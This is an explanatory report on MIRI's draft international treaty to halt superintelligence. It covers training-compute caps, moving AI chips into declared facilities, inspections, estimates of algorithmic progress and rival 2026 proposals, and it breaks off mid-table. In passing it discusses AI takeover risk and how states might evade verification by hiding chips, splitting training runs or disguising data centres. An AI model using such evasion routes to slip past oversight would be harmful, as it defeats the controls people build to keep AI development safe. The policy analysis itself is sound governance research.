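# Compute caps and chip consolidation in MIRI's draft treaty against premature superintelligence

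## What does the draft agreement propose, and why does it act on computing hardware?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has drafted a model international agreement under which states would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI) until people know how to build it safely. ASI means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote the text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out fifteen articles with a commentary on each, and draws heavily on arms-control treaties. The agreement would work mainly by controlling computer chips. States would cap the computation used to train an AI, gather AI chips in places open to inspectors, and monitor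 how those chips are made, sold and used.

The draft grew out of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The draft describes what a ban might look like in practice and allows that it might have to last for decades. It gives general reasons to doubt that developers will learn in time to make such systems share human aims, though it does not try to prove the danger in full. It then works out what governments that accepted this would have to do.

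The numbers in the text are the authors' best guesses, which they expect others to study and revise. They also write that the political will for such an agreement did not exist as of mid-2025, because neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. But in September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the superintelligence race. Writing in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions to follow. That autumn, MIRI noted that heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown.

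MIRI does not expect states to move straight from talk of pacing to a ban with foreign inspectors in data centres. Its *Summary*, a short account from May 2026, describes gradual steps. The United States and China would first jointly pledge not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin to track its own chips. Later they would notify each other of major training runs and test verification methods together, and binding limits would come after that.

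### The computing terms

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets or changes those numbers. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Developers usually begin with one large training run, called pre-training, which builds general ability from huge datasets. They then adapt the model in further runs, called post-training. The draft also counts any new training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect as post-training. Prompting a model doesn't change its parameters, so it doesn't count as training.

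Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. AI chips are processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic, and the draft uses one of them, NVIDIA's H100, to define its unit of computing speed. One H100-equivalent is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A single chip running continuously at that speed performs about 8.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so it would need about 32 years to reach 10^24, the total above which the draft bans a training run. Reaching that total much sooner requires many chips running at once, and the draft's hardware articles rely on this fact.

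### How the articles fit together

Article IV caps the total computing used in training, sets a lower cap for post-training, and requires developers to get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for work in a band below both caps. Enforcing these caps depends on being able to see who is computing, so Article V requires every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a facility that its government has declared to the agreement's technical agency. Under Article VI, monitors follow new chips from the factory until they are installed in such a facility. Article VII lets inspectors check what the declared chips are doing, because the same chip can run a permitted old model or train a forbidden new one.

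These provisions depend on one another. A register of chips is of little use if new ones leave the factory unrecorded, and inspectors who know where every chip is still cannot enforce the cap unless they can tell training from inference. Inspectors do not have to prove intent, which would be hard, because Article II presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence.

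Better methods also drive AI progress, so Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on faster AI chips and on training outside monitored sites. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Scher and colleagues think states can police these limits through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

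Enforcement begins with an inquiry, which the accused state has five days to answer. The possible responses MIRI lists range from extra monitoring and the surrender of hardware, through sanctions and visa bans, to targeted cyber or military operations against a facility developing ASI, even in a state that never signed. A party that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and cooperate while the others make sure it does not keep the capacity to pursue ASI.

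### Two versions, two kinds of government

An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the book's website. It disclaims any expertise in policymaking or international law. It proposes an International Superintelligence Agency modeled on the body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. All parties would meet in a conference with one vote each, and a 15-seat Executive Council would make most decisions by majority. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five seats, and elected states would hold the other ten.

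The November 2025 report proposes a much smaller central body. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and takes proactive decisions only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body coordinates monitoring and proposes changes to the thresholds, and either power can veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues reason that no AI agreement is viable without these two countries, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Verification also changes, with the two powers using their own intelligence services alongside the inspectors to check each other, so neither has to trust a central agency.

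This is probably closer to what Washington and Beijing could accept, but it weakens the agreement by making emergency changes easier to block. In an emergency, the head of the technical body may tighten a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The earlier text let a majority of the council keep the change in force, whereas the later text lets either power end it by objecting. The council also approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspect sites. Article III, read on its own, would let each power block a visit to its own territory.

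MIRI called the work ongoing when it announced the report, but the 2026 publications do not change its substance. In July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the main text under the same title in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's second conference. They kept the same thresholds and referred readers to the longer 2025 version for the agreement's articles. There is also a one-page summary of the agreement, which Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, call "Plan S".

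### The case for acting on chips

The authors would rather limit what an AI can do than how much computation goes into making it. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so a rule about abilities could only take hold once the model existed. By then, governments would have to control everyone able to run the model as well as everyone able to train another. In a talk on an earlier version, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compared the situation to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The authors settle for limiting computation as "an available proxy" because a developer can estimate it beforehand and an inspector can check it.

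If no one can predict what a training run of a given size will produce, that is a good reason to set some limit in advance, but a weaker reason to choose any particular number, because no one can say which size is safe either. Scher and colleagues admit this. They propose setting the cap low and letting the technical body test models from the monitored band, so that the thresholds can be corrected based on measured capability.

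Counting the computation used to train AI is useful because, according to MIRI, recent advances have come mainly from using more of it. MIRI also identifies two developments that could weaken this link. Developers need less computation each year to reach a given capability, and newer models, starting with OpenAI's o-series, become more capable with extra computation at inference.

Inference looks like a larger gap in the draft agreement now than it did when MIRI wrote it. Its authors judged that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Fifteen months later, Larsen and Dean count a company's internal inference as part of its capabilities research whenever it is used to improve models. The draft's restrictions on research would forbid much of this work, but its cap on training does not limit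 it, and the authors concede that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

Algorithms are harder to control than chips, which is why the draft agreement acts on hardware. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, agrees in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the dependence on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain gives governments real leverage. However, he thinks research on algorithms is much harder to monitor and prevent, and that any hardware that escapes the regime becomes more potent as methods improve. The central difficulty seems to be that the chip controls last only as long as the controls on research hold. The research controls don't have to be perfect to help, since slower progress in methods keeps a given cap useful for longer. How much they would slow progress is hard to know before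 anyone has tried them.

The remaining premise is that chips are easy to find. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips made by a handful of companies. MIRI describes software as considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. The premise holds up well for the largest data centres, but the cap is below the frontier, and a forbidden run just above it would not need thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which implies that about 130 could do it in three months. They are unsure how easily states could locate even a cluster of 1,000. They add that a different approach to AI might need far less hardware, and that the agreement would not be robust if that approach succeeded.

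The argument therefore depends on when states act. In late 2025, the authors believed their proposal would be technically sufficient to forestall ASI if states implemented it then. They did not extend that claim to later dates, and they expected delay to bring better algorithms, more widely spread hardware and perhaps secret state facilities.

### What the agreement would cost

MIRI concedes that the agreement would have several drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer losses. Governments would also gain powers over computing and researchers that they could use for authoritarian ends.

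MIRI responds to the concern about lost benefits by saying that people could keep using existing models, and that the technical body could exempt safe activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the cap. To prevent leaks, it proposes supervising and logging access to training data, barring inspectors from taking storage devices away, and using less intrusive methods at militarily sensitive sites. Its response to the concern about the American lead is weaker. It estimates that a unilateral American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That makes the lead look small, unless superintelligence is close, in which case six months could matter a great deal.

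They reply most fully to the concern about authoritarianism. They argue that, on the present course, a private company will probably build ASI with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. In the meantime, they say, narrow legal powers, multilateral controls and transparency could limit abuse of the agreement. The comparison with the present course has force, but it applies only if someone builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, and their main argument is that nobody yet knows how to do that. Carlsmith worries that international restraint itself tends to concentrate power and centralise AI development, and that states may unwisely cede ground to authoritarian rivals.

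Each of these replies rests on the claim that racing is worse. Scher and colleagues treat a 10% chance of extinction as enough to justify the agreement. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Most respondents gave a lower chance. A reader who puts the risk at 1% could still favour strict limits, but would have to weigh the losses much more closely than Scher and colleagues do.

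### Slower roads through the same hardware

Other 2026 proposals also regulate compute but aim to slow AI development. Larsen and Dean, writing for the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, want AI companies to log all the work their chips do, sort it by purpose, and publish the share of compute used for each purpose after an independent auditor has checked the figures. Companies would then limit capabilities research to a fixed share of their compute. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the point at which AI systems rapidly accelerate AI research, by one year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up a more durable regime, for which MIRI's agreement is one candidate.

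Larsen and Dean's scheme could start with companies alone, which is a considerable advantage over a treaty. But it has a measurement problem that MIRI's cap mostly avoids. Inspectors can check compliance with MIRI's cap by counting the operations in a training run, while Larsen and Dean's scheme requires someone to judge whether a given experiment improves capabilities, a category they admit they cannot define precisely.

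The other durable regime they have in mind is Plan A, a scenario laid out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the project's position as a belief that people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. MIRI's draft agreement would forbid much of the research that Plan A would make public.

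Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that under Plan A, companies and countries would accumulate chips through the 2030s, along with published algorithms that the governing consortium had judged too dangerous to use. A defector could use the banned algorithms almost at once, and a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week. MIRI's draft is less vulnerable to this because it restricts the research behind such algorithms and lets the council limit yearly chip production. But existing chips would stay in service, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a state that broke away could then build superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to stop it. They rely on strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement to prevent that.

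Carlsmith points to a difficulty in ending such a halt. Stopping everyone is simpler to design than a system that also continues safety research and approves further steps once they are safe, because joint approval may require rival states to share algorithms and other secrets. MIRI leaves the exact exit conditions open, but suggests a years-long record of solved alignment problems and, eventually, a globally monitored development project. If the halt lasted for decades, states would have time to work out the remaining arrangements, but if it began to fail after a few years, they would need them quickly.

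## How much training would be allowed, and would the limits hold?

Article IV of the draft treaty lets developers carry out training runs below 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need prior approval and monitoring, and each state must ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. Post-training has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP.

| Operations in the run | Pre-training a new model | Post-training |
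|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

A training run at the 10^24 FLOP cap would cost about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters by a search or learning method. This includes reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. They count either the total operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Chips can process 8-bit numbers roughly twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so without this rule, a count in 16-bit equivalents alone would let developers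 do about twice as many operations under the same cap by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

A developer might also split one long run into several that each stay under a threshold, because MIRI does not specify whether successive runs on the same model add up. Inspectors could refuse such a series of runs in the monitored band, but nobody reviews runs below 10^22 operations. MIRI concedes that the rules for counting operations are still ambiguous in places and need more work.

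### One run through the procedure

A university could train a new language model with 10^23 FLOP in about twelve days on a hundred H100s running at half their top 8-bit speed, for around $100,000 at MIRI's price. Before training started, the university's government would send the Coalition Technical Body a report with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total operations. The body's staff would examine the data under supervision, with a log of what they opened. If they didn't get enough access, they could refuse the run for that reason alone.

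Inspectors representing the United States and China must then visit the facility and approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or ask for changes. The inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, the technical body's list of permitted methods. The body also approves in advance small changes the university may make during training, and the university reports each one it makes. During the run, the body can monitor training and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. If the body finds worrying abilities or behaviour, it can pause that run, or every run of the same kind, until it judges that training can safely continue.

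The earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was easier on developers. States had to report a run in this band, but it counted as approved if the agency did not reply within 30 days. The agency could extend that period any number of times, though states could appeal against excessive delays. The agency kept the details confidential unless it found a violation. In the later version, the technical body shares information about declared runs with the US and Chinese governments, and the inspectors have no deadline.

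The two powers could therefore veto medium-sized training anywhere, including at each other's companies and at universities in third countries. They would also have many runs to review. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, found in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that at least 324 published models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, which leaves more than 200 between the two thresholds. Inspectors would also have to approve runs as small as 10^22 FLOP and the many runs that developers never publish.

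The technical body can exempt safe activities, such as medical technology, by letting a run exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision or by presuming approval for runs in the monitored band. The earlier version required a two-thirds vote of the council for such exemptions, but now the technical body decides and either power can veto. The main guide to what qualifies is Article VIII's distinction between specific applications and research that advances general cognitive abilities. A very large model trained on medical text could fit either category.

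The thresholds can change too, but either power can block a revision, and an emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. These rules make the caps hard to update, which is a problem if better methods keep increasing the capability gained from each operation.

### Why the authors chose these numbers

MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. Nobody knows how much training would raise the risk that far. Companies use scaling laws, measured relationships between the computation spent on pre-training and a model's error in predicting text. But that error doesn't readily translate into abilities such as doing AI research, and the relationships hold only while algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI therefore calls the cap a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to build superintelligence with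 the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins.

With so little evidence available, MIRI set the cap by comparison with existing models. It judged that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, though perhaps close to some dangerous abilities, and set the cap well below the compute used to train them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The cap is three to five times lower. MIRI wanted that margin because it expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and by then a training run of the same size would produce a more capable model.

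Arms-control treaties have also set limits below what states already had. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships. Their draft is less strict, since nobody has to delete a model that exceeds the cap.

That leniency is partly unavoidable, and it explains the separate limit on post-training. Developers had already released the weights (parameters) of many of the models above 10^24 for anyone to download. States cannot recall those files, but they can try to stop people from training the models much further. The authors give no calculation for setting the post-training limit at 10^23.

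MIRI set the lowest threshold, 10^22 FLOP, high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models trained with about that much compute have so far seemed harmless. Nobody would inspect runs below the threshold, so MIRI admits it is also gambling that 10^22 FLOP would be too little for superintelligence even if someone secretly discovered much better methods.

### How far the cap now lies below the frontier

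The largest known training run, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. That is 500 times the cap. Epoch AI also finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Outside estimates for the biggest models of 2026 are higher still. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that one, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, was trained with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A calculation in *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, shows how to reach such a number. About 200,000 H100s, drawing 300 megawatts, can perform roughly 4 × 10^20 8-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, they would complete 1.3 × 10^27 in three months. The estimate depends on a guess about how many chips a company would devote to one run, but if it is roughly right, the cap is less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the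 largest models.

The number of models trained with more than 10^24 operations must also have grown well past the 50 to 100 of mid-2025. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26, a hundred times the cap, by the start of 2027. A large company can now perform 10^24 operations quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform 10^24 operations in about 25 minutes.

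Other existing and proposed thresholds are much higher. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose systemic risks, which are subject to extra duties but not banned. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes a ban, with an example limit of 10^27 FLOP.

### How better methods would loosen the cap

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the computation needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 could do after two years what took 9 × 10^24 at the start. The cap would lose its margin below DeepSeek-V3 in one year and its margin below gpt-oss-120B in about a year and a half. Scher and colleagues chose the cap in 2025, so most of that buffer has probably gone already.

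Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The technical body would have time to lower the thresholds if methods improved steadily, but it might get little warning of another jump that large.

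This is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. Without the research limits, monitors would have to track clusters a third as large each year to keep the same control over capabilities, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. The authors doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. The list of permitted techniques connects the two sets of controls, because inspectors who find an unlisted method in a training run have evidence of forbidden research.

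Most newer estimates are faster than threefold per year. Scher returned to the question in December 2025, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, using data on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark index, Scher measured how quickly the least training compute needed to reach that score fell. The median fall was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Scher settled on an estimate of 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between 2-fold and 200-fold.

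The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and one commenter argued that a method so sensitive to the choice of models was unreliable. But the commenter agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress, and made a forecast for the following year that implied about 13-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter essay, reviews the literature and gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three lower estimates of roughly three- to fourfold, though one is based on the price of running models.

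| Yearly gain | Source of the estimate | What a 10^24 run would match after two years | Time until it matched Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 9 × 10^24 | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2.7 years |
| 20-fold | Scher | 4 × 10^26 | 2.1 years |

These projections assume that research continues at full speed, so they show what the restrictions would have to prevent. Scher's rate also describes catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. Followers have an advantage because they can train on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Catch-up is the right measure of how soon a run under the cap could equal Grok 4, but it is a poorer guide to superintelligence, since nobody would have a stronger model to copy. Today's strong models would stay in use under the agreement, however, and developers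 could distill them unless the technical body kept distillation off its list.

The Epoch AI essay's author also thinks most of the gains come from better training data. This is a problem for the draft, because Article VIII restricts improvements in training methods, and MIRI expects the agreement to limit improvements in data only "to some extent". Inspectors could object to a dataset used in the monitored band, but they would not see datasets used below it.

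The author's other explanation, that some innovations help more as training gets larger, is more favourable to the cap. In one set of experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If many advances work like this, researchers confined to small runs would gain less from them and might not notice them. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the cap, so they are weak evidence about what happens near it.

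### Is computation the right thing to limit?

MIRI accepts that the FLOP used in training track danger only roughly, since a smaller run with good data and algorithms can produce a better model. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) put 98 statements to experts, who were divided over what role training compute thresholds should play. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends them as one of the best available ways to pick out potentially risky models for further scrutiny. MIRI would use them to ban training runs, which makes errors more serious. If a threshold for a ban is ten times too high or too low, it could let through a dangerous model or forbid many harmless ones, whereas the same error in a threshold for scrutiny leads regulators to examine too few or too many models.

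MIRI argues that inspectors can check a compute limit, and that computation tracks capability better when methods stay the same, as they largely would under the agreement. The second argument is fair, but it makes the cap's accuracy depend on how well the research restrictions keep methods from changing. *AI breakout time* proposes setting the limit by how long a skilled team would need to build dangerous AI after breaking a pause. That is closer to what governments care about, but they would need a forecast that MIRI says nobody can make.

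Developers have also improved models by means other than larger pre-training runs. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes this to gains from post-training. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of its predecessors, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The draft covers part of this shift, because reinforcement learning counts as training and falls under the 10^23 FLOP limit. Scher believes that most models in the catch-up study used less than a tenth as much compute for post-training as pre-training. If so, 10^23 FLOP is a generous allowance for a new model at the cap.

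An extra 10^23 FLOP of training is a small addition to an old model that used hundreds of times more, but a new technique might make that addition far more effective. Scher and colleagues name better use of fine-tuning or inference as a major risk to the agreement, and again rely on the research restrictions to prevent it. Article IV doesn't limit inference. In the catch-up study, Scher argues that inference is less important to catastrophic risk than whether a model can do the task at all, because running a model usually costs little compared with what a malicious actor can spend. One paper put the cost of developing a successful cyberattack with AI at about $24. The commenter who disputed Scher's method disagreed here too, arguing that the cost of inference still matters for tasks at the edge of current abilities.

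People who think the cap is too strict can point out that models much larger than it allows are in daily use without catastrophe. MIRI answers that it doesn't know how far above today's models the danger begins, and that setting the cap too high could do irreversible damage. States could also raise the cap later. Someone worried mainly about job losses might find the cap too loose, and want a limit so low that nobody ever trains a better model than today's. MIRI wants only to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, and sets the cap below the frontier only as a precaution.

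MIRI acknowledges that a higher cap would make violations easier to detect, since monitors would notice 100,000 chips working on a 10^26 FLOP run much more easily than 1,000 chips working on a 10^24 FLOP run. The team gave this advantage little weight when choosing the cap, so inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters.

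## Which chips must move into declared facilities, and how would they be found?

States would have to find and declare every "covered chip cluster", which Scher and colleagues define as a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s (15,824 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 1,280 gigabytes in total). Chips belong to one set if they share a site, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on the same job. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits a second, so unrelated home computers would not count.

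Three servers with eight H100s each form a covered cluster if they are in the same building. A single NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 server, which holds 72 newer chips, also counts as a covered cluster, as does a group of 32 Google TPU v6e chips. Two eight-chip servers contain exactly 16 H100s and stay within the limit, as does a collection of old gaming consoles. There is no sharp boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, so the rule would apply to any chips that could train or run AI models and together exceed the limit.

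After the first version, MIRI added the memory limit to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small sites, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains.

### Why the limit is 16 chips

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. At half that speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16. They would reach 10^22 FLOP, where runs begin to need approval, in 7.3 days, so someone with 16 undeclared chips could skip the approval process fairly easily. Reaching the 10^24 cap, above which training is banned, would take two years. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think training on such a small scale probably poses minimal risk.

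The limit works less well for the post-training cap. The same 16 chips would reach that cap of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so the owner of a small undeclared cluster could exceed it by post-training a downloaded model.

The limit looks too strict, since 16 H100s would need about a thousand years to repeat the training of Grok 4. It is this low because the training cap is low, and a cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow clusters of 1,600 H100s with the same two-year margin.

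Better methods would also make the 16-chip limit less safe over time. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a cluster as safe as 16 chips are today could have only about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. At the tenfold rate that Epoch AI considers most likely, it could have fewer than two chips after one year.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says the limit may have to come down, for example to eight chips, the number it says the book gave as clearly safe. But if the research restrictions failed and methods kept improving at the threefold rate, halving the limit would offset less than eight months of progress.

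### What states and owners would have to do

Article V gives each state 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and send the Coalition Technical Body a register. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers and how they are connected, and the state must update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wants to move AI chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval, and inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, because someone might repair them and use them elsewhere.

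Inspectors must be able to reach the facilities, perhaps within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If a state spreads its chips over too many sites to monitor, the technical body can make it consolidate them further.

Owners would keep their chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are if their operators installed monitoring and security equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them into a shared facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, because cloud customers already work this way. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the largest of these customers, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. The move would be harder for a hospital or laboratory that bought its own machines to keep sensitive data on the premises.

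MIRI's draft suggests that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use with fair compensation. The government could also buy chips from willing sellers or offer owners cheap electricity in a monitored facility. Letting owners keep their chips would keep the cost manageable. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. Buying them all at the draft's price of about $31,000 each would cost very roughly $600 billion.

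Compensation would not settle the objection about secrecy, because a register of every cluster, including those of armies and intelligence services, is also a list of targets. The authors see an advantage in gathering chips in known places, where states can more easily watch and disable them, because this discourages anyone from breaking out of the agreement. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified annex to the START I treaty of 1991. The United States and China probably already know where each other's largest data centres are, so they would reveal less by declaring those than by declaring small military sites. A smaller country would be giving its list to a body over which the United States and China each hold a veto.

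### Why the authors reject easier options

States would find it easier to agree on a voluntary register, but some owners would refuse to join, and the states that did join would still suspect each other. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

Another option is to ignore existing chips and track only new ones, which will soon outnumber them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in chips it makes for Google. MIRI replies that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. A thousandth of the chips sold by the end of 2025 is 20,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours.

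Remote monitoring would let owners keep their chips where they are, but today's chips don't support it. Manufacturers could add location tracking through a firmware update, but owners could decline to install it, and a determined state could probably defeat it anyway. MIRI thinks better mechanisms might one day make consolidation unnecessary, but until then inspectors need physical access to the chips.

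### The order of the search

Appendix D sets out a timetable that begins with the largest clusters. Before the agreement took effect, governments would track clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents. On the first day, officials and foreign inspectors would go to the major data centres to prevent chips from being smuggled out, and every owner of a covered cluster would have to report it.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for monitoring | Time the smallest in the group needs to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time the largest needs |
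|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Under 3 hours (at 100,000) |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days | 12 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years | 117 days |

Each deadline roughly matches the time that the smallest cluster in its group would need for a banned training run, so it protects less against the larger clusters. An owner of 9,000 unreported H100s could finish seven runs of 10^24 FLOP if the authorities took the full ten days to find the chips.

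Starting with the largest sites and owners would quickly bring most of the world's computing power under monitoring. Scher and colleagues fitted a curve to data on existing AI supercomputers and found that a few large sites hold the vast majority of chips, although most clusters are small. Ownership is also concentrated, so officials could get much of the first register from five companies. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

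The timetable conflicts with Article V, which gives states 120 days to consolidate every covered cluster, while the appendix allows two years for those of 16 to 100 chips. A state that kept to the appendix would be in breach of the agreement after 120 days. The slower schedule seems more realistic, because the authors expect clusters below 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, and some states may have to build new data centre space before they can move any chips. In their notes on Article V, they consider adding stages to the article, but worry that this would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

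Negotiators would have to settle the question before anyone signed. If most states missed the 120-day deadline for innocent reasons, a missed deadline would no longer help identify a state that was hiding chips.

### What searchers could see

Electricity explains most of the difference between large and small sites. An H100 draws 700 watts, which MIRI compares to the power use of an average American home. The chip alone uses only about half as much as a home, going by Epoch AI's estimate that 1.9 gigawatts would supply 1.5 million homes. But cooling and other equipment roughly double a data centre's power needs, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so the comparison works if it includes each chip's share of the whole facility's power.

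A site with 100,000 H100s therefore needs about 140 megawatts, as much as 110,000 homes. It has large transmission lines and a substation, and gives off heat that satellites can detect. A site with 10,000 needs about 14 megawatts and is still conspicuous. A site with 1,000 needs 1.4 megawatts. Sixteen chips need only about 22 kilowatts, as much as 18 homes, and would not stand out in an ordinary commercial building. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a site of a given computing power is becoming slightly harder to detect. OpenAI's fleet used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025.

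A state could try to disguise a large data centre as another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter or a desalination plant. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit all such facilities. They think a state could bury the power lines, but satellites would see the digging. People outside government can already learn a good deal about large sites. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

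For smaller clusters, searchers would have to rely on records and people. The authors rate each method separately for a government's search of its own territory and for foreign verification. The table gives the cluster sizes, in H100-equivalents, at which they call a method very useful.

| Method | Search at home | Foreign verification |
|---|---|---|
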